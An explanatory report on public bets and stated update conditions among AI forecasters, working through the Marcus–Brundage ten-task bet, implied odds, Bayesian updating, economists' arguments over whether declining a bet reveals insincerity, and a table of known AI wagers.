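# Why AI researchers rarely bet in public or say in advance what would change their minds

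## What a public bet and an update condition are

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how soon machines will match people at nearly all intellectual work, a level of ability the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). They disagree as much about how dangerous such machines would be. Most of this disagreement takes place in interviews, essays and surveys, where no one has to say later whether an opinion was right.

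A public bet is a wager between named people on a stated outcome, with the terms and stakes published. An update condition is an observation that a person says in advance would change a stated belief, ideally along with how much the belief would change. Either one lets others hold the person to an opinion. In this report, "AI researchers" means academics, laboratory staff and independent researchers. Writers and economists also bet on AI, sometimes against researchers, and their habits may differ.

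### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier after six years there. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

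Four of the tasks are within an ordinary adult's reach:

- follow a new film well enough to know when to laugh and to explain the plot twist;
- answer questions about a new novel;
- write a short biography or obituary without inventing facts;
- pick up the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two need an expert:

- write a persuasive legal brief that cites no imaginary cases;
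- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

The last four would stretch the most able people alive:

- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, again on that condition;
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

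The terms of a bet are the wording, deadline, data source and judge that decide who wins. Marcus and Brundage wrote theirs carefully. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. Ten unrelated systems with one skill each do not count, though some tailoring to the task is allowed. A task counts as done if AI could do it with modest resources (they suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort), even if nobody has thought it worth trying. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and set the pass mark at 20 proofs out of 20.

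The bet still depends heavily on the judges. The two men will choose a panel by mutual agreement, and its members will have broad discretion and months to deliberate if they need them. They will need that discretion because nobody has a measure of "Pulitzer-caliber". Three of the ten tasks demand prize-winning work, so AI cannot reach the threshold of eight without producing at least one prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. If AI managed the other seven tasks and its only serious candidate for the eighth were a novel, the panel's opinion of that novel would decide the bet.

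### What the odds imply

The implied probability of a bet is the chance of winning at which a bettor breaks even. Let p be Brundage's chance of winning. He stands to gain $2,000 with probability p and to lose $20,000 with probability 1 − p, and the two balance when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), which gives p = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

A bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. For Marcus, that is 2,000 / 22,000, or about 9%.

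These figures are minimums. Someone who cared only about the stakes would take Brundage's side only if he put his chance of winning above 91%. Marcus's side is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of AI falling short above 9%, including people who are almost certain of it. Taking the bet at 10:1 therefore doesn't show how much worse odds Marcus would have accepted. Marcus and Brundage later added a note to this effect, saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and do not indicate any lack of confidence on Marcus's part, and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

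The bet's terms were very generous to Marcus, judging by outside forecasts. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. With a 17% chance of winning, Brundage would lose $16,260 on average. Either he thought his chances were much better than the forecasters did, or he wanted something from the bet besides good terms.

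He probably wanted something besides good odds. Both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so if Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity he picks. They wrote that they wanted to contribute to public discussion by making concrete predictions. The pledge doesn't change the 10:1 ratio or the 91% it implies, provided that each man cares equally about where each dollar goes. But losing $20,000 hurts much less when it goes to a charity someone else picked than when it goes to an opponent, so agreeing to the bet is weaker evidence of belief.

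Implied probability also reflects only what a bettor believed when signing. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a different wager, one of the bettors lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in four and later to about one in eight. He acknowledged that, at this last estimate, the other side would come out ahead on average, but he kept to the bet.

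### The ten tasks in late 2026

The latest known tally of all ten tasks was old by late 2026, and it comes from Marcus, one of the bettors, who has a stake in the result. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he looked back on 2025 and wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any".

The biggest news since then, which bears on the discovery task, came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The original version was more than 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning. The business site Inc. Russia reported that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had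 finished a series of independent technical checks, and that the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised the problem as solved.

Whether such a result would satisfy the bet depends on the words "little or no human involvement". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the achievement amazing but argued that it had needed months of expert human guidance, that current AI could not have managed it alone, and that it had not yet produced any new techniques. He did not mention the bet, but by his account the task remains undone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the month's results far more enthusiastically, but it also reports that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the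 initial strategies. Alpöge's own account fits Marcus's argument less well. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right starting point but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The discovery task looks unmet so far, because a specialist chose the approach. The proof task looks closer to being met. Alpöge and Claude formalized their own enormous argument in Lean, which is impressive, but the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 on other people's proofs from different areas of mathematics. Progress in mathematics is also weak evidence about the tasks involving films, obituaries or legal briefs, and the judges don't have to rule until the end of 2027.

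### Surveys, predictions and scored forecasts

Most statements about the future of AI have far fewer explicit terms than this bet. Survey answers have the fewest, and they are usually published as averages, so no named person can be shown to have been wrong.

A dated prediction is a forecast with a named author and a deadline. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. He put no money on it and appointed no judge. A year later he graded his own predictions and found sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence ones correct. He may well have been right, but a rival might have graded some of them differently, and a dated prediction doesn't include an agreement on who decides.

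A challenge is also not a bet. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenges the head of Tesla to a bet, but such an offer tests only the challenger's belief until someone accepts it.

A scored forecast states a probability and is graded by a fixed rule, usually the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, includes one from Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. None did, so the forecast scores (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, arrived within eleven months of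 McLau's deadline, but the Brier score gives no credit for being close on the date or for having the right idea about the wrong company's model.

One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since unlikely things happen, so the method needs many forecasts. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has ten, on video games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. Half described tasks that AI was given roughly an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and half described harder ones at roughly 20%. The author then graded them as of 13 August, delegating much of the work to two AI models. A larger pool of forecasts makes it possible to compare groups of forecasters. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions,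 had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

A bet needs an opponent, who has good reason to challenge vague wording before agreeing to the terms. A lone forecaster can leave "AGI" undefined for years. But a bet reveals less than a forecast about what someone believes. A forecaster can give a probability of 70%, while a bet on an event at even odds shows only that the bettor probably thought it more than 50% likely.

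An update condition ties an observation to a change of mind, which neither a bet nor a forecast requires. Brundage could lose, pay up and go on believing what he believed before. The bet does contain part of an update condition, because both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they did not say how strong, or what either would conclude from six. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of the forecasts that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, does something similar when it sets out the best case against one of its grades and invites readers to argue it. An opposing argument becomes an update condition only when it comes with an observation that would settle the matter.

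### How much a piece of evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

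For example, Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid the scientific results of November 2026. His odds went from 1 to 65/35, or about 1.86. If those results alone moved him, he was treating them as about 1.86 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it does not. If he had written beforehand that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would take him from 50% to 65%, that would have been a good example of an update condition.

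It would also have committed him to lowering his estimate if no such proof appeared, because when an observation would strengthen a belief, its absence should weaken that belief at least a little. Suppose he had given the proof a 20% chance of appearing by some deadline. His 50% must equal the average of his estimates with and without the proof, weighted by the chance of each, so he would have to drop to about 46% if the deadline passed with no proof.

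People who agree on the facts can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Marcus wrote that the Riemann proof fitted his 2024 prediction that AI would gain more in mathematics, where a computer can verify each step, than in other fields. For him the ratio was close to 1, so the news gave him little reason to change his mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought it was grave news. In remarks that Zvi quoted, he called the Riemann Hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He may be right, but a warning sign attributed to "people" doesn't commit any particular person to changing their mind. Someone who chooses a ratio after the event can pick one that preserves their old opinion, so the ratio tests that opinion only if they write it down beforehand.

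R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* includes three opinions that came without a deadline, a judge or a stake. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, on a definition that an AI agent could meet by creating one briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Marcus thought the whole framing was wrong. Why are opinions like these so much more common than binding tests of them?

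## Two opposed views of what declining a bet shows

One view is that people who won't bet on their stated opinions don't fully believe them. The economists Robin Hanson, Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan, all of George Mason University, have defended versions of this view for years, and their colleague Tyler Cowen has opposed it for about as long. The four argued mostly about unemployment, inflation and the European Union, but their reasoning applies equally to a researcher who says that AGI is three years away and won't bet on it.

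### A tax on careless talk

Tabarrok (2012) gave the first view its slogan in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. He explained it a year later in *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with Cowen. People who talk carelessly lose more bets, so betting costs them money. Like other taxes, it also reduces the supply of what it taxes, because people who expect a challenge think harder and speak more precisely. Tabarrok added that even small bets change what people say. He thought this was one reason prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, work well with small sums.

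Caplan is much harsher. On Econlib (2016), he recalled thinking of betting as a game for fools until he met Hanson. He had since concluded that intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". He later wrote on Econlib (2021) that people who never bet are aware, "deep down", of their own ignorance.

Caplan explained in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets* that he wants to help people find the few thinkers worth hearing. He hopes that an expectation of betting will silence some of the vague and boastful commentators, who greatly outnumber the careful ones. Anyone who takes his "Bettor's Oath", reproduced in Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), promises, when challenged, to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant". The charge of insincerity is therefore narrower than the insults suggest, because a researcher who responds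 to a challenge by admitting that she overstated her point has kept the oath without betting.

It is less clear how much a willingness to bet should persuade anyone else. In the comments on Hanson's post *Bets Argue*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, one participant said betting was a reasonable way to persuade because it shows what the bettor believes. Another replied that strong belief about a controversial question is weak evidence that the belief is true. Both can be right, because a bet may be good evidence that the bettor is sincere but poor evidence that the belief is true. This is why Caplan relies on long records rather than single bets.

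### Caplan's record

Caplan (2016) listed nine bets won, none lost and thirteen still open. By June 2017 he had won 14 out of 14. In *What a Bet Shows* (Bet On It), he conceded that one win proves little, since someone who offers 1000:1 and loses may only have been foolish about the odds. But he compared a series of wins to a tennis ranking, which nobody earns by luck. He later announced on Econlib that he had won 20 out of 20, and in March 2024 Metaculus counted more than 20 public bets without a loss.

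Scott Sumner, an economist who doesn't bet himself, considered Caplan's betting record extraordinary. He pointed out on Econlib that the odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one, and he thought Caplan's bets were, on average, close enough to even odds for the comparison to apply.

The coin-toss figure is right only if Caplan had a 50% chance of winning each bet. If he chose bets he had a 95% chance of winning, his chance of winning all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Some of his bets were even safer. He once staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not become the next US president, which implies a probability of at least 99.5%, so his readers learned almost nothing when he won.

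Sumner thought Caplan usually took the side a betting market would take. Caplan replied in *Why I Think I Win My Bets* that this doesn't explain how he finds that side when there is no market to consult. That's fair, but if he regularly gets even odds on near-certainties, his record is better evidence that his opponents were overconfident than that he has unusual foresight.

Some of Caplan's wins also depended on the exact terms. In 2008 he bet that no EU country with more than 10 million people would leave before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't formally leave until 30 days after he had won. One reader of his blog, Bet On It, thought he had been right in substance, because the original dispute was about whether the EU would collapse. Another thought that the departure of one large country had been a very bad proxy for collapse.

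His streak may end with a bet about global temperatures that doesn't resolve until the late 2020s. A commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog, expected him to lose it but added that 23 wins and one loss would still be very impressive.

### The bet on Caplan's exams

One of Caplan's readers summed up his method as betting against extreme events and dramatic change. Caplan applied it to AI in January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm. He wrote in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Matthew Barnett, who was studying AI trends at the research institute Epoch AI, disagreed and bet him $500 at even odds.

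By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan will grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A- on at least five. If he suspects that an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

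Caplan's side began to look weak within three months. OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader gave it the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, and would have come fourth in the class. In Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted surprise and "no small dismay". He suspected at first that his own blog post had put the answers into GPT-4's training data. But he then gave GPT-4 a new exam, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* he reported that it scored 74 out of 90, where 50 earned an A.

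In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the first exam himself and also gave GPT-4 an A. He was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet, because its margin was not huge and the bet required A's on five of six exams, which is harder than getting one. An AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam, independently of the others, would earn at least five A's about 89% of the time.

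No settlement or concession is known, so the bet is still open and Caplan's record is formally intact. He will very probably lose, since developers have released far stronger models than GPT-4. In July 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, gave him a 7% chance of winning, according to a list beside the question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, though play-money odds are weak evidence.

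The bet did much of what supporters of betting say bets should do. It turned a vague complaint about hype into a test, and Caplan publicly admitted his surprise almost six years before the deadline. But it also shows the limits of a betting record, since about 20 straight wins on politics and economics did not make him a good judge of AI. A reader of *AI Bet!* had warned that anyone who relies on base rates will always predict that a new technology will disappoint, and will be right at least 95% of the time but miss every technology that transforms the world. People consult AI forecasters largely to learn whether AI is one of those exceptions.

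Caplan has also made two bets against much larger effects of AI, though they won't test his judgement of AI any time soon. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out another wager with Barnett, who wins if annual world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which runs to the end of 2044.

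### Investments as the real bets

In a post that Caplan (2009) quotes, Cowen wrote that he feared Caplan's demand for bets would become "a tax upon ideas". He asked why nobody demanded that scholars publish their investment portfolios, which he called their real bets. Caplan answered that bets tax false ideas, and also the habit of thinking out loud and then refusing to back down when listeners offer good criticism. He later responded to Cowen's challenge by describing his own portfolio on Econlib.

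By 2013 Cowen used "portfolio" to mean much more than shares and bonds. On Marginal Revolution he wrote that anyone who wants to know what people really think should look at whom they married, what they spend and how they use their time. He considered a $100 bet trivial by comparison. Most people rarely re-examine their finances, he reasoned, so a wide range of positions must suit them about equally well, and a small bet leaves them within that range. They can therefore bet for the pleasure of taking sides, much as a sports fan cheers for a team. Cowen also noted that Caplan's own academic work holds that people become more rational as the stakes rise, which is a reason to doubt that tiny stakes reveal their real beliefs.

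Caplan's best reply is that buying shares is a poor way to back a specific prediction. Suppose someone predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% and a critic tells him to buy shares if he is so sure. The market may already expect that fall, in which case the shares are no bargain even if he is right. Share prices also depend on many other things that he may know nothing about. To win a bet on the unemployment rate, he only needs to be right about that rate and find someone who disagrees. Readers on Econlib objected that anyone who merely agrees with the market has no special insight, and that winning such a bet only means finding a sucker. This objection weakens Caplan's claim to unusual judgement, but it doesn't answer his argument against Cowen's claim that portfolios show what people think.

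Tabarrok also argued, more generally, that a portfolio can reveal only a few coarse beliefs because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy. He added that many people with plenty of opinions about the future have no portfolio beyond their own skills. Caplan proposed a test in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*. If portfolios reveal beliefs, Cowen should be able to describe a random person's beliefs from their portfolio.

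Buying AI shares doesn't show that someone expects AI to end the world. The blog Strange Loop Canon discusses Cowen's question of why people who expect this don't act on their belief in the market. A common reply is that they did, by buying Nvidia shares, and got rich. Those shares were a bet that AI would become big, and they would have paid just as well if it had also been harmless. Careers are just as hard to interpret. A person might join an AI laboratory because she expects wonderful things from AI or because she is terrified of it and wants to help make it safe. Cowen is right that researchers stake far more on their careers than on any bet, but a career doesn't show when they expect something to happen or how likely they think it is.

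### Smith's two inflation bets

Even an explicit bet may reveal nothing about the bettor's beliefs. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2013) argued that people who draw conclusions from a single bet make the basic financial error of looking at one asset and ignoring everything else its owner holds. He still liked the idea of making people bet, because he thought commentators on the economy were far too sure of themselves.

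He had made two bets himself. The economist Brad DeLong gave him 50:1 odds that inflation would not go above 5%. Smith then gave 25:1 odds on the same question to the investment strategist Patrick Chovanec, who took the side that Smith had taken against DeLong. Rice (2015), in *Betting odds*, works through the payoffs using equal stakes. With $100 as the basic stake, Smith's position was:

| | Inflation above 5% | Inflation below 5% |
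|---|---:|---:|
| Bet with DeLong | +$5,000 | −$100 |
| Bet with Chovanec | −$2,500 | +$100 |
| Both together | +$2,500 | $0 |

Smith's bet with DeLong, seen alone, would imply that he put the chance of high inflation above 1/51, or about 2%, while his bet with Chovanec, seen alone, would imply that he put it below 1/26, or about 3.8%. Together, the bets meant that he could not lose, whatever he believed. He could have guaranteed himself a profit of roughly $96, whether or not inflation was high, by raising the basic stake in the bet with Chovanec to about $196.

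Tabarrok accepted this example but thought it unusual. Smith needed two people who would bet on the same question at very different odds. Most bets create a new asset that no one else is trading, such as Tabarrok's bet with Caplan on how a certain expert would answer a question. It would also be hard to find a market in Caplan's midterms, or in the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage chose. So Smith's trick is probably a minor problem for bets on what AI can do, but it matters more for bets on company revenues, which people can offset in the stock market.

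### A bet on an AI market crash

A hedge is a bet that someone takes because it pays out when other things go badly for them. It doesn't need a matching bet elsewhere, so Tabarrok's reply doesn't rule out hedging. In a LessWrong discussion of Smith's post, readers gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes after years of studying them. Winning would be some consolation if his work had been wasted, and he would be too pleased to mind losing if black holes did exist. An AI researcher could bet against her own life's work for the same reason.

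The wager described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* shows how hedging affects a bet on AI. Remmelt, a critic of the AI companies, staked $5,000 against $25,000 that there would be a crash by the end of 2026. The terms define a crash as any two of the following:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion;
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million;
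- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the last of 2026.

At these stakes Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. At the one-in-eight chance that he later gave himself, he would lose $1,250 on average:

(1/8 × $25,000) − (7/8 × $5,000) = −$1,250.

But he had a use for the money that made it worth more after a crash. In an earlier offer, Remmelt, in *If there turns out not to be an AI crash*, planned to spend his winnings on organisers once a crash had happened, and invited other people to hedge too. Suppose that a dollar after a crash is worth k times as much to him as a dollar without one. He then breaks even when

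1/8 × $25,000 × k = 7/8 × $5,000, which gives k = 1.4.

If donors would be poorer after a crash and organisers would have more to do, 1.4 isn't unreasonably high, so the bet could make sense for someone who thought a crash less likely than the odds imply. But Remmelt seems to have wanted good odds as well as insurance. When someone asked why his earlier offer gave the other side such poor odds, he said he wanted to make a profit.

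A bet can also be stronger evidence of belief if it adds to a risk the bettor already carries. Remmelt's opponent needed to be at least 83% sure that there would be no crash. If he also had a job or savings that depended on AI, he stood to lose more than the bet in a crash, so he would have needed to be surer still. Laboratory staff who own shares in their employer add to their risk in the same way when they bet against a crash, but if they bet on one they may just be buying insurance. Readers can't tell whether a bet reduces or adds to a bettor's risk unless the bettor discloses what else they have at stake, which bettors rarely do.

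### How much a cautious person will stake

Even people who mean what they say and have nothing to hedge may decline a bet because they can't afford to lose it. Economists often model this caution with logarithmic utility, in which the utility of wealth W is ln W. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, so losing a given sum lowers utility more than winning it would raise it.

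Take someone with $100,000 who sincerely believes there is an 85% chance of no AI crash, and offer her the side that stakes $25,000 to win $5,000. On average she would gain $500, since 0.85 × $5,000 − 0.15 × $25,000 = $500. But her expected utility would change by

0.85 × ln(1.05) + 0.15 × ln(0.75) ≈ −0.0017.

The result is negative, so she should refuse. With $200,000, the same calculation gives a slightly positive result, so she should accept. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore give different answers only because one is richer.

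She wouldn't have to refuse every stake. If p is her chance of winning and b is what she wins for each dollar staked, the fraction of her wealth that maximises expected utility is

p − (1 − p)/b.

Here that is 0.85 − 0.15/0.2 = 0.10, so she would ideally stake $10,000 to win $2,000. She would turn down any stake above about $19,400. The formula gives a positive number whenever the odds favour her, so risk aversion of this kind reduces the stake but never to zero.

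Risk aversion hardly matters for small bets. To accept Caplan's $500 exam bet at even odds, the same person would need to be about 50.1% sure of winning, rather than 50%. A researcher who is "highly confident" can't plausibly cite risk aversion as a reason for refusing to bet $500, or $50. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib complained that even at 10:1, getting people to bet $10 on something they had just claimed to be 100% sure of was "like pulling teeth". This is only an anecdote, but it fits Caplan's view much better than it fits an explanation based on risk.

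But small bets also have small rewards. Someone 60% sure of winning $500 at even odds expects to gain $100, but she has to negotiate terms, keep track of the bet for years and perhaps chase the loser for payment. Sumner gave roughly this explanation on Econlib in December 2024. He cares little about money and a great deal about avoiding aggravation, including the stream of challenges that a public bettor attracts. He would want to consult his wife before making a bet large enough to matter, and she wouldn't enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars on politics. He compared people who taunt non-bettors to children who dare a boy to pull a girl's hair and call him scared when he won't, though he may simply be kind.

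Sumner also gave an example that is hard to reconcile with Caplan's theory. Before the 2024 US election, he publicly gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of winning the popular vote, while betting markets, as he recalled, gave 25% to 30%. If a contract paying $1 cost 27.5 cents, a $100 stake had an expected payout of about $182 by his estimate. He didn't buy any contracts because opening an account seemed like too much trouble. Trump won the popular vote. One election can't show that 50% was the right estimate, but Sumner had published a precise opinion that differed sharply from the market's, which would be unusual for a blowhard.

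He also objects on more philosophical grounds, because he considers markets and business cycles largely unpredictable and dislikes what he calls the "cult of prediction". He claims to know which policy would prevent large swings in total spending, without claiming to be good at forecasting them. Some AI researchers could say something similar, since knowing how to make a system safer doesn't require knowing when someone will build it. This is a good excuse for declining to bet on dates, unless the researcher has already announced one.

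### Why an offer to bet is a warning

Another respectable reason to refuse a bet is that the person offering it may know something the other person doesn't. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a version of this idea for rational traders who start from the same beliefs, have already shared out their risks as well as they can and get no pleasure from gambling. If it is common knowledge that all of them are willing to trade, none of them can expect to gain, so private information alone gives them no reason to bet with one another.

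For example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a laboratory will announce a certain result this year. An employee of the laboratory offers her an even bet that it will. By her own estimate, she has a 60% chance of winning. But the employee may have seen promising results, so he is more likely to offer the bet if the announcement is coming, say three times as likely. By Bayes' rule, her odds of an announcement should triple from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. That leaves her a 33% chance of winning, so she should decline. If she accepts anyway, the employee should wonder what she knows, and he may want to withdraw.

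As a teenager, one Econlib reader made three or four bets with his brother, each time completely sure he was right, and lost them all. He concluded that when his brother was willing to bet, his brother was probably right. Another reader thought that an opponent's willingness to bet is less of a warning in a public debate, where neither side has much hidden knowledge. For AI, then, the warning should matter most when outsiders bet against laboratory staff, who see results months before anyone else, and much less when two academics who have read the same papers bet each other.

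This argument is a weaker defense of refusing bets than it may seem. If the employee's offer gives the outsider a good reason not to bet, it also gives her a good reason to change her mind. Once she has declined because he probably knows better, she can't reasonably keep telling people that the chance is 40%. Caplan is right that she should then recant, as his oath would require.

People do bet in practice, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. Bettors may start from different beliefs, underrate their opponents, want a hedge, enjoy betting or, like Marcus and Brundage, hope to improve public debate. There is nothing wrong with these reasons, but they make it harder to tell exactly what a bettor believes.

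### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether intellectuals owe the public a bet, but much of the rest is about checkable facts.

Tabarrok claims that small stakes change what people say, and he complained that Cowen never offered a specific prediction to test against this claim. Experimenters could collect forecasts from similar people with and without money at stake, then compare the forecasts' wording and accuracy.

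Caplan's theory implies that people who refuse bets know less, or believe less firmly, than people who accept them. Sumner's case counts against it, but settling the matter would require comparing many bettors and non-bettors who have all given probabilities on the same questions.

If the trouble and risk of betting explain most refusals, more people should accept bets once someone else drafts the terms, holds the money and keeps the stakes modest. If Caplan is right, many will still refuse, or will say they were less confident than they had sounded.

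It also matters how often bettors are hedging, but learning this would require them to disclose what else they stand to gain or lose. Another open question is whether a good betting record on one subject carries over to another. One critic on Econlib suggested that Caplan publish 50 or 100 predictions a year with probabilities, so that readers could measure his judgement regardless of which opponents he found to bet against.

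## How many bets there are, and who makes them

Nobody has counted all the public bets on AI. The table below lists thirteen, mostly from English-language blogs and forums, so it over-represents people who blog. It would miss a bet between two colleagues for a dinner on next year's test results. It also leaves out challenges that nobody accepted, such as Marcus's (2022) challenge to Elon Musk. Marcus first offered $100,000 and drew up five tests, of which AI had to pass at least three.

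| Date | Parties and their work at the time | Stakes | Question | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Ray Kurzweil (inventor), Mitchell Kapor (software entrepreneur) | $10,000 each | Will a machine pass a Turing test by 2029? | Open |
| 2017 | Bryan Caplan (economist), Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI safety researcher at a nonprofit) | $100 paid first, $200 repaid | Will AI end the world before 2030? | Open |
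| 2022 | Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (AI safety researcher at a nonprofit) | – | Will AI win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025? | It did, as Yudkowsky bet |
| 2022 | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (researchers on AI trends), two takers | – | Will early signs of AGI appear? | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded |
| January 2023 | Caplan, Barnett (Epoch AI) | $500 each | Will AI earn A's on Caplan's exams by 2029? | Open |
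| 2023 | Barnett, Ted Sanders (employer not stated) | $1,000 against $4,000, in shares | Will world output or energy use jump 30% above its old peak by 2043? | Open |
| July 2023 | Barnett, Caplan | $500 against $2,000, in shares | Will world output do so? | Open |
| 2024 | Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn (writers on an online forum) | €10,000 paid first | Will AI kill everyone by the end of 2027? | Open |
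| – | Caplan, Holden Karnofsky (employer not stated) | – | How much will AI change the economy by the end of 2044? | Open |
| December 2024 | Gary Marcus (cognitive scientist), Miles Brundage (independent policy researcher) | $2,000 against $20,000 | Will AI manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027? | Open |
| 2025 | Remmelt (critic of AI companies), one opponent | $5,000 against $25,000 | Will the AI market crash by the end of 2026? | Open |
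| May 2025 | Grilo, David Manheim (forecaster) | 2:1 | Will US unemployment pass 8% by about mid-2027? | Open |
| August 2026 | William MacAskill (philosopher), Samuel Albanie (Google DeepMind), Tom Cohen (employer not stated); against them Benjamin Moll (economist), Andrew Ho (employer not stated) | $60,000 against $240,000 | Will US output per person grow 15% in a year by the end of 2033? | Open |

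The table names twenty people, and only one of them, Albanie, clearly worked at an AI laboratory when he bet. *Samuel Albanie*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and a former assistant professor at Cambridge. None of the twenty clearly held an academic post in machine learning at the time. Sanders, Cohen, Ho and Karnofsky may also have been laboratory staff or academics in the field, so the total is between one and five. Brundage would have counted too if he had bet three months earlier, before he left OpenAI.

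Nine of the thirteen bets involved Caplan, Barnett, Yudkowsky or Grilo. Most of the other bettors are economists, or belong to the rationalist community or to effective altruism, a neighbouring movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People in these circles expect one another to bet on what they assert. This fits the simplest explanation for why AI researchers rarely bet, which is that most of them work where nobody expects it. But the list of bets comes largely from these circles' own websites, so it would show the same pattern even if researchers elsewhere bet fairly often.

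Only two of the thirteen bets have ended, and the side that expected faster progress won both. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu challenged people who thought AGI might be only a few years away. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Caplan wrote on Bet On It that Barnett seemed likely to win their exam bet.

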